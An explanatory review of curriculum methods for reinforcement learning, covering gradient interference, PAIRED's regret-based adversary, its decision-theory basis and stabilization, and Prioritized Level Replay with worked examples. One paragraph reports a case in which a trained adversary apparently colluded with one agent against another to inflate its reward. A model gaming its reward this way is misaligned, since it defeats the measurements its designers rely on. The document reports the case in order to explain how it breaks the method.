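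Schaul and colleagues argue that a teacher that chooses tasks by recent learning progress can worsen the imbalance, because it favors the task the agent is already learning faster. ALP-GMM offers some protection because it also counts declines as progress. But in the example, task 2 improves about fourteen times as fast as task 1 declines, so task 2 would still get most of the practice. Selection by p(1 − p) would also favor task 2, by a factor of about four. Once the agent has mastered task 2, either teacher would switch to task 1 and shorten the plateau. Schaul and colleagues did not test any teachers, so the net effect in practice is unknown.

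### Conflicting evidence from language models

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether skills interfere with one another when language models learn them through reinforcement learning. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, science, logic and programming. When the model learned the four subjects one after another through reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose on all of them, for example from 31% to 43% on logic puzzles. When it was instead trained in stages by supervised learning on written solutions, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to 9%.

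To explain the difference, Zhu and colleagues trained the model on each subject separately and compared the total changes in its weights. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for changes at right angles and −1 for changes in opposite directions. The average between subjects was about 0.00001 with reinforcement learning and at least 0.1 in absolute value with supervised learning. The changes were also more than 200 times smaller with reinforcement learning.

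A similarity that close to zero means the changes were practically unrelated, but it doesn't measure gradients during joint training. Two random directions in a space of a billion dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.00003, so small, scattered changes will almost always look unrelated. Zhu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect little conflict between the gradients. Their algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces only the differences between them, which cancels whatever the attempts have in common. Yet when they mixed all four subjects in one training run, accuracy rose only about half as much as with training in stages. They mention an imbalance between the subjects' gradients as a possible cause.

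Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, directly measured the gradients of a model with 8 billion weights, trained on mathematics and open-ended chat in the same batches. The gradients from the two tasks often conflicted, and the amount of conflict differed between the network's modules, the separate blocks that make up each layer. Cai and colleagues therefore applied PCGrad to each module separately. Compared with plain mixing, this raised one model's average score across a range of tests from 25.9 to 30.2 and another's from 40.4 to 44.9.

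Most of that gain does not depend on treating modules separately, since PCGrad applied to the whole network reached 30.1 and 44.2. Projection also seems to achieve something here that rescaling does not. Cai and colleagues tried normalizing the advantages within each subject, which resembles the reward rescaling that helped the summed loss on Meta-World, but the second model reached only 41.9.

The type of task may explain why the two studies disagree. The four subjects Zhu and colleagues used all require reasoning toward a definite answer. Cai and colleagues combined mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, with chat, where a second model scores the response for quality. Mathematics training made their model's choice of words less random, while chat training made it more random. Training on them in sequence also caused forgetting. One model scored 31.0 on chat when chat came last,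 but −0.1 when mathematics followed it.

### Variety that helps transfer but slows later learning

Interference also matters when the training levels change over time, as they do under any teacher that responds to the student. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied such changes in Banyan, a grid world similar to Minigrid. The agent must carry objects around a map and combine them in the right order to make a goal object. A generator varies the map, the objects and the structure of the recipe separately, so Seth and colleagues could control how much variety the agent met.

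Agents that had trained on more maps, objects or recipe structures lost less of their success rate after a single switch to new levels. Seth and colleagues then trained agents on ten sets of levels in a row. In each set they combined n maps with n recipe structures, with n ranging from 1 to 256.

At n = 16, the success rate at the end of each set rose from about 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. At n = 256, the agents started each new set with a success rate close to the one they had reached on the last set, but they hardly improved, ending at 79% on the third set and 81% on the tenth. Meanwhile, their success rate on the first set rose from 77% to 93%, although they had stopped training on it. They were still learning what the sets had in common, but not the details of the current set. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, with lower success rates.

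Seth and colleagues doubt that interference in the shared network fully explains the loss of learning at high variety. Giving each set of levels its own output layer did not restore learning, and neither did larger networks, a different memory architecture or continued practice on earlier sets. They suggest that what an agent learns first may bias everything it learns later. Most of these experiments used only three runs per condition. Seth and colleagues also tested the remedies one at a time, so a combination might still work.

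A teacher that keeps moving to new levels could cause learning on one level to undo learning on another. Domain randomization avoids this problem because its distribution never changes. But Seth and colleagues switched levels abruptly and without regard to what the agent could do. They did not test the kind of sequence a teacher creates when it changes levels gradually and keeps returning to old ones.

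### Distinct tasks and levels of one generator

Nearly all of this evidence comes from different kinds of tasks. Yu and colleagues compared the gradients of two robot tasks, Cai and colleagues those of mathematics and chat, and Zhu and colleagues the weight changes from four school-like subjects. Schaul and colleagues name games with several rooms or levels as likely cases of ray interference, but they did their calculations on the small example with matching actions. Seth and colleagues trained on many levels from one generator, but recorded success rates, not the angles between gradients. Lyle's study of interference and generalization in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) comes closer to this setting because it includes agents trained on Procgen's generated levels.

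Results from distinct tasks could overstate the conflict between mazes. All mazes share the same rules, actions and goal, and skills such as following a corridor help in most of them, so their gradients should often point in similar directions. But the results could also understate the conflict, because junctions that look alike can require opposite turns in different mazes.

Comparing the gradients of two mazes is simple in principle, but estimates from a few episodes are so noisy that they will look almost unrelated even if the true gradients agree or conflict strongly. A fair test would therefore need many episodes per maze, and a baseline comparison between two independent batches from the same maze. Schaul and colleagues suggest instead training a separate network for each task on the same fixed data. If the separate networks learn where the shared one stalls, interference is the likely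 cause.

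## Training against an adversary rewarded for regret: PAIRED (2020–2023)

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues proposed using a second agent to distinguish unsolvable levels from those currently too hard for the student. If the second agent succeeds on a level where the student fails, the level is solvable and the student still has something to learn. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), rewards a level-building neural network with the difference between the two agents' returns. Earlier level-building adversaries were rewarded simply for lowering the student's return.

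### Why a worst-case adversary builds impossible levels

In worst-case training, also called minimax training, the adversary's reward is the negative of the student's average return. The idea comes from robust control, where engineers design a controller to withstand the worst disturbance within known limits.

A maze has no such limits. The lowest possible return is zero, and the adversary can guarantee it by walling in the goal, which takes only two pieces of wall if the goal is in a corner. A difficult but solvable maze may give the adversary the same reward at first, but the student can learn to solve it. A walled-in goal gives the adversary that reward every time, so it has no incentive to build anything else, and the student learns nothing.

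Designers can restrain the adversary by hand. POET, a 2019 method that generates terrain for a two-legged robot, discards terrains using a reward threshold that its designers chose. Setting such a limit requires knowing how hard a level may be, and the right limit changes as the student improves.

### Regret and three decision rules

If U(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, the regret of π there is

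Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

In a maze with a walled-in goal, both terms are zero, so the regret is zero. Regret is also close to zero in a maze that the student already solves quickly. An adversary rewarded for regret instead of for the student's losses therefore has to look for levels where the student fails but could succeed.

Dennis and colleagues connect the choice of training levels to an older problem in decision theory, how to choose when the probabilities of different situations are unknown. They match three classic decision rules to three ways of training.

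| Decision rule | Policy it selects | Matching training method |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason (Laplace) | Highest average return, with all levels weighted equally | Domain randomization |
| Maximin (Wald) | Highest return on its worst level | Worst-case adversary |
| Minimax regret (Savage) | Smallest regret on the level where its regret is largest | PAIRED, approximately |

A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose the student can search a maze for the goal or give up at once. Searching subtracts 0.2 from its reward, finding the goal adds 1, and giving up leaves the reward at 0. Only 15% of the mazes are solvable, and the student cannot tell which ones, but searching a solvable maze always finds the goal.

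| Policy | Return if solvable | Return if unsolvable | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Domain randomization favors giving up, because searching has an average return of 0.15 × 0.8 − 0.85 × 0.2 = −0.05. It would favor searching only if more than 20% of the mazes were solvable, so the student's behavior depends on the share of impossible mazes the designer included. Worst-case training favors giving up if even one maze is unsolvable. Of these two policies, minimax regret selects searching, because searching an unsolvable maze has a regret of 0.2, while giving up on a solvable one has a regret of 0.8.

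A student can also choose at random between searching and giving up. If it searches with probability q, its regret is 0.8(1 − q) on solvable mazes and 0.2q on unsolvable ones. Its worst-case regret is the larger of the two, which is lowest when they are equal, at q = 0.8, where both are 0.16. Strictly speaking, the minimax regret policy therefore gives up on one maze in five.

The example also shows that unsolvable levels have zero regret only if failed attempts carry no penalty. In this example, a student that searches has a regret of 0.2 on every unsolvable maze. If the student searches with probability 0.8, the adversary gains the same from solvable and unsolvable mazes. This student cannot gain by changing its policy only when 80% of the mazes are unsolvable. The problem does not arise in the Minigrid mazes of Dennis and colleagues, where every failure returns zero. It can arise in walking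 tasks that penalize a fall, because a robot that stands still on an impassable track does better than one that tries and falls.

### When minimax regret implies success

Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if three conditions hold. Every outcome must count as either a success or a failure. The worst success must have a higher return than the best failure, by a margin larger than the spread of returns among successes and larger than the spread among failures. There must also be some policy that succeeds on every solvable level.

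In the proof, the policy that always succeeds has regret of at most the spread within a class, which is less than the gap. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has regret of at least the gap, so it cannot have the smallest maximum regret.

The other two rules lack this property. Suppose one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, while another scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second, where success is impossible. Maximin selects the first policy, which never succeeds, because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. For average return, Dennis and colleagues use five levels and six policies. One policy scores 75 on every level, which counts as a success. Each of the other five scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. Under a uniform distribution over levels, each of these five averages 80 and beats the policy that always succeeds. Under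 any other distribution, the mean of their five average scores is still 80, so at least one of them averages 80 or more.

However, the theorem does not cover policies that succeed only some of the time, because their expected return falls in the gap between success and failure. In the search example, the student that gives up on one maze in five has a smaller maximum regret than one that always searches. In the example with five levels, a student that picks one of the specialists at random has a regret of 20 on every level, compared with 25 for the reliable policy, yet it fails a fifth of the time. This exception is important because neural network policies usually choose their actions at random.

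The maze reward also violates the condition on the spread. A success can be worth anything from 0.1 to almost 1, but the slowest success is worth only 0.1 more than a failure. Ignoring the discount, a student that takes the full 250 steps to reach a nearby goal can have a regret of almost 0.9, while a student that fails a long maze whose shortest route earns 0.75 has a regret of only 0.75. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that even a perfect minimax regret policy for the maze reward solves every solvable maze.

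### How PAIRED estimates regret

The best possible return on a level is usually unknown, so PAIRED uses a second agent's return in its place. The student is the *protagonist*, the second agent is the *antagonist*, and the *generator* is the network that builds the levels. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes on it.
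3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. The difference is the regret estimate.
4. The generator and the antagonist learn with the regret estimate as their reward, and the protagonist learns with its negative.

The antagonist's best episode is closer to the optimal return than its average would be, and Dennis and colleagues found that using it made the reward less noisy. It also means that the estimate can be positive when the two agents are equally good. Suppose both succeed with probability p, success pays 1, and the antagonist plays two episodes. At least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)², so the expected estimate is

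1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p)

This is the level's learnability, so the generator earns most from such a pair on levels that they solve half the time.

Both agents can also train on the ordinary maze reward, because neither can affect the other's return. When Dennis and colleagues compared the two rewards, agents trained on the ordinary reward learned to solve longer mazes. They suspect regret is too noisy a reward because neither agent observes what the other does. Even so, they used agents trained on regret for their transfer tests, after tuning on a separate set of mazes.

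The speed bonus in the maze reward leads PAIRED to favor the easiest levels on which the protagonist fails, even though PAIRED has no explicit rule for difficulty. If the antagonist solves a maze in 20 steps and the protagonist never does, the generator gets a reward of about 0.93, ignoring the discount. If the antagonist needs 120 steps, the generator gets only 0.57. Once the protagonist learns the easier maze, the difference between the two agents' rewards on it shrinks, and the generator has to find something harder. With a flat reward for success and no discount, the generator would get the same reward for both mazes and would have no reason to prefer the easier one.

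The generator starts with an empty grid. Its first action places the agent, the second places the goal, and the next 50 place pieces of wall, each on one of the 169 tiles. Placing a wall on an occupied tile has no effect, so the generator can build mazes with fewer than 50 pieces of wall. It observes the whole unfinished map, the current step number and a list of random numbers that lets it produce a different maze each time.

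Dennis and colleagues also tried a generator that moved across the grid tile by tile, placing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. Its protagonists solved mazes with an average path length of only about 2, compared with about 15 for the other design. They suspect that the untrained generator mostly produced impossible mazes, on which neither agent could learn and the regret was always zero. The placement rule may also have contributed, because placing the agent or goal again moved it to the current tile, so an untrained generator would usually leave both close together in the bottom row. In either case, PAIRED depends on the random levels at the start including some that at least one agent can solve.

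### What the equilibrium theorems guarantee

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if the three networks are in a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and generator are also *jointly* playing their best response to the protagonist. Under this second condition, the antagonist and generator act as a single player whose gain is exactly the protagonist's loss, so the result follows from the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games.

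Coordination matters because the generator and the antagonist can be stuck even though both would gain by changing together. Suppose the antagonist has never learned to open doors because the generator never builds any. The generator earns nothing by adding a locked door, since both agents fail, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to open doors, since its levels have none. This can be a Nash equilibrium in which the protagonist cannot solve any level with a door.

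Without coordination, the guarantee is weaker, but in any Nash equilibrium the protagonist still does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. If the antagonist did better on some level, the generator could earn a positive reward by building it, but the protagonist could reduce that reward to zero by copying the antagonist's policy. This guarantee means little if the antagonist is weak, and *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that a generator cannot keep training the protagonist if the antagonist stops improving.

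Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. In the search example, a student that always searches has its highest regret on unsolvable mazes. If the generator builds only those, the student learns to give up, and its regret becomes highest on solvable mazes. If the generator then switches to solvable mazes, the student learns to search again. The two players can keep circling the equilibrium, in which the student searches 80% of the time, without settling there. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge. Even if training converges, learning can stall at the regret bound, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024).

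### The original maze experiments

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with three other methods: domain randomization, a worst-case adversary that used the same kind of generator but no antagonist, and worst-case training with populations of three adversaries and three students. They ran each method five times. The mazes that PAIRED built started with short paths and few walls and gradually became more complex. The PAIRED protagonists solved longer mazes than the students trained with any other method. Students trained against worst-case adversaries, with or without populations, solved mazes about as long as the ones that students trained with domain randomization solved.

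In the transfer tests, all methods performed well when only the number of randomly placed walls changed, although worst-case training was clearly worse with 50 walls. The methods differed more on hand-designed mazes that required long routes.

| Test maze | Domain randomization | Worst-case adversary | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from five training runs with ten attempts each, so PAIRED's results correspond to 20 and 9 successes out of 50. Ten attempts by the same network are not independent evidence about the training method, and five networks are a small sample. Dennis and colleagues also chose the settings using validation mazes that included another labyrinth and another maze. The results are good evidence that PAIRED can teach navigation skills that the other two methods did not teach in these runs, but the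 PAIRED students still failed most of the time in both mazes.

Two variants tested the importance of a fixed antagonist. In one, the antagonist was whichever of two agents did better on a level. The other used a population of agents and compared the best one with the average. Both variants solved shorter mazes than the original and transferred less well, though still better than domain randomization and worst-case training. Dennis and colleagues take this as a sign that coordination between the generator and antagonist matters in practice. But the variants also estimated regret differently, so the lack of coordination may not be the only cause.

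### A robot pushed by the adversary

In the hopping-robot experiment, the adversary controls the extra forces on the joints. Dennis and colleagues first trained the robot for 100 iterations without an adversary. They then raised the adversary's maximum strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 iterations and continued training with the adversary at full strength.

Once the worst-case adversary reached full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary also lowered the reward but kept the task possible, because forces that made both agents fall would have given it no reward. When Dennis and colleagues changed the robot's mass and friction, the PAIRED robot collected more reward than the robot trained against the worst-case adversary. The comparison did not include domain randomization, so it shows an advantage only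 over worst-case training.

The adversary in this experiment received only the time-step number and could not observe the robot. The protagonist and antagonist experienced the same forces. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising behavior by AI systems, describes a continuous-control trial in which the adversary changed the resistance of a joint during the episode. The adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart, making the task easier for the antagonist and applying stronger forces to the protagonist. The researchers never fully established how, but the two agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's state revealed which one was playing.

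Such collusion breaks the regret estimate, which assumes that both agents face the same level. The antagonist's return no longer shows what the protagonist could have achieved. A maze generator cannot collude this way because it finishes the maze before either agent starts.

### Why the generator learns slowly and unstably

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, attribute much of PAIRED's difficulty to the generator's own reinforcement learning problem. The generator takes 52 actions, each with 169 options, to build a maze with 50 walls, and receives a reward only at the end. That reward does not show which walls affected it. The same maze can also earn a different reward later in training, because both agents have changed. The generator may therefore be learning to exploit a weakness that the protagonist no longer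 has.

In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), Jiang, Dennis and colleagues argue that PAIRED is inherently slow to adapt because the generator can respond to the students only through gradual changes in its weights. They report that the original maze agents took 3 billion training steps, and that methods that merely selected from random mazes outperformed them well before 250 million steps. *CLUTR* (2022) adds that the generator has to learn from its reward alone which levels resemble one another. *Diversity Induced Environment Design via Self-Play* (2023) notes that training two agents also requires more computation.

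Mediratta and colleagues identify two ways training breaks down. In the mazes, the generator often stopped exploring and settled on a narrow set of designs, which is called entropy collapse. These designs had very few walls, so the students had few obstacles to practice on. In CarRacing, a racing game in which the generator designs the track, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist. The generator could then keep earning regret from very simple tracks that only the antagonist could drive, and the protagonist never caught up.

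The racing failure is evidence against the argument that PAIRED keeps its levels within the protagonist's reach. The antagonist's success proves that a level is solvable, but not that the protagonist can learn it from its own attempts. The adversary's preference for easy levels helps only if the protagonist eventually masters them.

### Stabilizing the generator

Mediratta and colleagues gave the generator and both agents a larger entropy bonus to counter entropy collapse. They also penalized the protagonist when its action probabilities differed from the antagonist's, so that a protagonist that had fallen behind would partly copy the agent that could already solve the level. In a two-way version, the antagonist also copied the protagonist.

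They tested these changes in mazes with exactly 25 wall placements, mazes with 0 to 60, and CarRacing. The table shows the average success rate on twelve test mazes and the average score on 20 tracks modeled on Formula One circuits. The comparison methods, Robust PLR and ACCEL, do not train a generator. Robust PLR trains the student on random levels with high estimated regret, and ACCEL also makes small random edits to such levels.

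| Method | 25 walls | 0–60 walls | CarRacing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% | 21% | 26 |
| With entropy bonus | 45% | 52% | 498 |
| With one-way copying | 18% | 49% | 129 |
| With two-way copying | 18% | 11% | 220 |
| With bonus and one-way copying | 59% | 47% | 386 |
| With bonus and two-way copying | 39% | 45% | 641 |
| Comparison method | 64% (Robust PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) | 531 (Robust PLR) |

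The entropy bonus helped in all three settings, but copying helped much less consistently. Copying without the bonus lowered the success rate in the mazes with 25 walls, where a generator that builds almost empty mazes gives the agents little useful behavior to copy. Copying can also weaken the generator's reward, because two agents that behave alike produce little regret.

The best combination differed in each setting, so the method is hard to recommend for a new task without further tuning. Mediratta and colleagues chose their configurations partly on three of the 12 test mazes and three of the 20 tracks, so the best results may be somewhat too favorable. Part of the gain also reflects a weak starting point, because their version of PAIRED had no entropy bonus in the mazes, whereas Dennis and colleagues had already given the generator a bonus of 0.1 for their transfer tests.

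In CarRacing, the improved PAIRED clearly beat Robust PLR. In the mazes with 25 walls, the difference between them was within the margin of error, and in those with 0 to 60 walls, PAIRED still fell short of ACCEL's average. In that last comparison, the PAIRED agents trained for fewer steps than ACCEL (250 million versus 400 million) but with more updates (30,000 versus 20,000).

Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned generator with ACCEL's random editing, while still using the difference between protagonist and antagonist to decide which levels to keep. This change alone gave a success rate of 50% in the mazes with 0 to 60 walls, about the same as the learned generator with an entropy bonus. When the protagonist also copied the antagonist, the rate rose to 79% over ten training runs, compared with 75% for ACCEL. PAIRED's highest maze score in these experiments came from a version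 without a learned generator. However, ACCEL had averaged 61% on the same test mazes in the earlier comparison with five runs, 14 points lower, so small differences between averages in these experiments are weak evidence of which method is better.

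## Replaying the levels with most left to learn (2020–2021)

A teacher can also generate levels at random and only choose which ones the student should practice again. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021) proposed such a method, PLR, in *Prioritized Level Replay*. It trains no generator or second agent, and needs only a simulator that returns the same level whenever it receives the same identifier, such as a random seed. After each episode, PLR scores the level based on the critic's prediction errors, and it replays high-scoring levels more often.

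### Scoring a level by its prediction errors

The critic's one-step errors δₜ are usually called temporal-difference (TD) errors. PLR combines them into the same advantage estimate Âₜ that PPO uses, takes its absolute value at every step, and averages over the T steps of the episode:

score = (1/T) Σ |Âₜ|

The score is high when the student does much better or much worse than the critic predicted. Without the absolute value, errors in opposite directions would cancel.

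A simple case shows which levels this favors. Suppose success pays 1 and failure 0, there is no discounting, λ = 1, and the critic correctly predicts the success rate p throughout the episode. The error is then 1 − p after a success and p after a failure, so the average score is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is twice the learnability of the level, so the score favors levels that the student solves about half the time.

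A level that the student always fails can still start with a high score. If the critic predicts 0.30 and the student fails, the score is 0.30. After more failures the critic may predict only 0.02, lowering the score to match, even though the student is no better at the level. If the student later learns a useful skill on other levels and begins to succeed at this one, the critic's prediction is wrong again and the score rises. Jiang and colleagues call this the Value Correction Hypothesis. They expect the largest errors on levels at the edge of the student's ability, so replaying high-scoring levels should produce a curriculum without an outside measure of difficulty.

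The argument holds only if the critic can distinguish unsolvable levels from solvable ones. If an unsolvable maze looks like a solvable one within the student's small field of view, the critic's best prediction is an average over both, so the unsolvable maze keeps a positive score. A maze with a randomly opening gate also keeps a high score however long training continues, because no critic can predict the outcome of a single episode.

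When λ is below 1, the score also depends on the length of the episode. Suppose the critic predicts 0.30 until the last step of a failed episode. With λ = 0.95 and no discounting, the score is about 0.24 for an episode of 10 steps but only 0.024 for one of 250, because most steps in the longer episode are too far from the error at the end to contribute much. Failed episodes in a maze run to the time limit, so unsolvable mazes get lower scores for a reason unrelated to what the student could learn there.

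### From scores to sampling probabilities

PLR ranks the levels it has seen from the highest score to the lowest. The probability of replaying level i based on its score is

P_S(i) = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β)

where a smaller temperature β concentrates the probability on the top levels. Only the order of the scores counts, so one extreme score cannot distort the rest.

Scores also go out of date, because the student keeps changing after it leaves a level. PLR therefore adds a second distribution based on staleness, the number of episodes since the level last came up. If c is the current episode count and Cᵢ the count when level i was last played, then

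P_C(i) = (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

and the replay distribution mixes the two:

P_replay = (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C

For example, a buffer might hold four mazes at episode 100, with β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3. The exponent 1/β is 3.33, so the weights for ranks 1 to 4 are 1, 0.099, 0.026 and 0.010.

| Maze | Score | Last played | Probability by score | Probability by staleness | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
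| A | 0.40 | 98 | 88.1% | 2% | 62.3% |
| B | 0.25 | 90 | 8.7% | 10% | 9.1% |
| C | 0.05 | 60 | 2.3% | 40% | 13.6% |
| D | 0.02 | 52 | 0.9% | 48% | 15.0% |

Maze A gets most of the practice. Maze D has the lowest score but comes up more often than B, because the student may have forgotten it in the last 48 episodes. If the student masters A and its score drops to 0.03, B ranks first and its score-based probability rises to 88%.

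In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues used β = 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. The second-ranked level then has about a thousandth of the weight of the first, so sampling by score alone would almost always pick the top level. Variety has to come from the staleness term, new levels, and changes in the ranking as the student learns. This may be why PLR did worse than uniform sampling when they removed the staleness term, though sampling by staleness alone was also worse than uniform sampling.

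Before each episode, PLR randomly selects whether to replay a level or draw a new one. With a fixed training set, the probability of replay equals the share of levels the agent has already seen. If it has seen 50 of 200 levels, the probability is 25%. With an unlimited supply of levels, the probability of replay is constant and the buffer has a fixed size. Once the buffer is full, a new level can replace only the level with the lowest replay probability, and only if the new level has a higher score. In the maze example, that level is B, so a new maze needs a score above 0.25 to enter the buffer.

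### Results on Procgen

Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark. In the easy version, each student trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels of one game and then played 100 episodes on unseen levels. They ran each method ten times per game. For the hard version, they used 500 training levels, 200 million steps and five runs.

"Prioritized Level Replay" compared PLR with uniform sampling and with TSCL, an earlier teacher that selects levels by how fast recent returns are changing. Two other methods, mixreg and UCB-DrAC, modify the training data rather than the choice of levels. UCB-DrAC, which trains on altered copies of the game images, had the best previous results on the benchmark. The table gives the average test return as a percentage of the return with uniform sampling.

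| Method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 100 | 100 |
| TSCL | 103 | 104 |
| mixreg | 114 | 111 |
| UCB-DrAC | 130 | 127 |
| PLR | 128 | 135 |
| UCB-DrAC with PLR | 176 | 183 |

PLR alone did about as well as the previous best method and brought statistically significant gains on 10 of the 16 games. Combining the two methods raised test returns by more than 76%, but two games account for much of that gain. On the easy version, the combination multiplied the average return by about six in Dodgeball and by almost four in BigFish. The mean gain over the other 14 games is about 30%, and the median over all 16 is about 21%.

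Jiang and colleagues chose PLR's settings by test return on the easy version, which may have inflated the easy results. They reused these settings on the hard version without further tuning, and the gains were at least as large. The experiment measures only success on new levels from the training family. It also helps the critic, which can learn the expected return on each level because the same few hundred keep recurring.

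The scoring rule also mattered. Jiang and colleagues tried alternatives such as the randomness of the policy's actions and the signed advantage estimate, and each helped in some games but not in others.

### Evidence for a curriculum

Procgen levels have no difficulty labels, so Jiang and colleagues tested the Value Correction Hypothesis on two types of Minigrid environment with labelled levels. In one, the student crosses one to four rooms to reach an object. In the other, it may have to find a key under a box, move a ball out of the way and unlock a door. PLR did not receive the difficulty labels, but during training it shifted its replays from easier levels to harder ones. On the larger set of locked-door levels, this shift began only after about 4,000 updates.

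In his thesis, Jiang reports average test returns of 0.85 with PLR and 0.53 with uniform sampling on the smaller locked-door set, and 0.73 and 0.65 on the larger one. On the rooms task, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.80. Each average comes from only three runs.

On the larger locked-door set, a student trained with PLR on 6,000 levels also did better than one trained by uniform sampling from all roughly 4 billion possible levels. But the students in these experiments saw the whole grid, which made it easier for the critic to tell levels apart. The rise in difficulty is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove that the prediction errors caused the better test results.

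### A game with two teachers

Later in 2021, a larger group that included Dennis connected PLR to the theory behind PAIRED. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang and colleagues describe training as a game between a student and two teachers, which they call dual curriculum design. One teacher, the generator, produces new levels, and the other, the curator, selects earlier ones to replay. Different choices for the two teachers give the existing methods and a new one, REPAIRED.

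| | No curator | Curator |
|---|---|---|
| Random generator | Domain randomization | PLR |
| Generator rewarded for regret | PAIRED | REPAIRED |

The original PLR trains the student on both new and replayed levels. Let f be the fraction of training episodes on new random levels, and let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible return. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the curator always picks the levels with the highest regret and the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the student's largest regret is at most 2Bf above the smallest achievable value.

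The bound follows because, in equilibrium, the student cannot gain by switching to a minimax regret policy. The switch could lower its return on the random levels by up to B per episode, so it could raise its return on the replayed levels by at most fB/(1 − f). The student's regret is largest on the replayed levels, so its worst-case regret can exceed the minimum by no more than this amount. That amount is at most 2Bf when f is at most one half. For larger f, 2Bf exceeds B, so the bound holds automatically.

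When returns lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound of 1 at f = 0.5 is uninformative. At f = 0.05 the bound is 0.1, and at f = 0 the student's policy is exactly a minimax regret policy.

Jiang and colleagues also construct an example in which training on random levels moves the student away from minimax regret. The table gives the returns of four policies in a version with 100 levels.

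| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Levels 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Compromise 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A student that picks one of the two specialists at random has a regret of 0.5 on levels 1 and 2 and 0.3 elsewhere, and no policy has a smaller maximum regret. If half the training episodes are on random levels and the rest replay levels 1 and 2 equally often, each compromise earns 0.3 on average and each specialist about 0.26. The student therefore mixes the compromises, and its regret on levels 1 and 2 rises to 0.7. If the student trains only on replayed levels, the specialists earn 0.5 on average, so the student chooses them instead. This lowers its maximum regret but also its average return over all 100 levels, which is 0.01 for the specialists and 0.3 for the compromises.

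The theorem suggests changing PLR so that the student stops learning from new levels. In Robust PLR (PLR⊥), the student still plays each new level so that the curator can score it, but the program updates the policy only on replayed levels. If half the episodes are replays, the student makes half as many gradient updates for the same number of simulation steps.

Many random levels are unsolvable or already mastered, and Robust PLR keeps most of them out of the policy updates. This filtering could also explain its advantage in experiments, even if training never gets near an equilibrium.

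### Two estimates of regret

The theorem assumes a curator that maximizes regret, while PLR's original score measures the size of the critic's errors. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that are closer to regret. The first, positive value loss, counts only errors in the student's favor:

positive value loss = (1/T) Σ max(Âₜ, 0)

It estimates how far the student's better episodes exceed its usual return, on the assumption that a good episode shows what is achievable. The estimate is biased because it still depends on the current policy, which may be far from optimal.

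The second, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), compares the critic's predictions with R_max, the highest return the student has ever achieved on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ (R_max − V(sₜ))

The maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) score estimates the gap between the student's best result so far on a level and the result it expects now. When rewards are dense, Jiang and colleagues use only the student's prediction at the start of the episode, so the score is R_max − V(s₀).

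The average scores are easy to calculate with an accurate critic and the same simplifications as before. Every solvable level in the table has a best possible return of 1, except the random gate.

| Level | True regret | Original PLR score | Positive value loss | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but never solved so far | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
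| Solved 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate that opens at random half the time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

MaxMC equals the true regret once the student has solved a level, so it favors levels that the student has solved at least once but usually fails. Positive value loss favors levels with a success rate near one half. Neither score can distinguish a hard level from an unsolvable one before the student's first success, which is the problem PAIRED's antagonist was meant to solve. Both also give the random gate a high score, although the student has nothing left to learn there.

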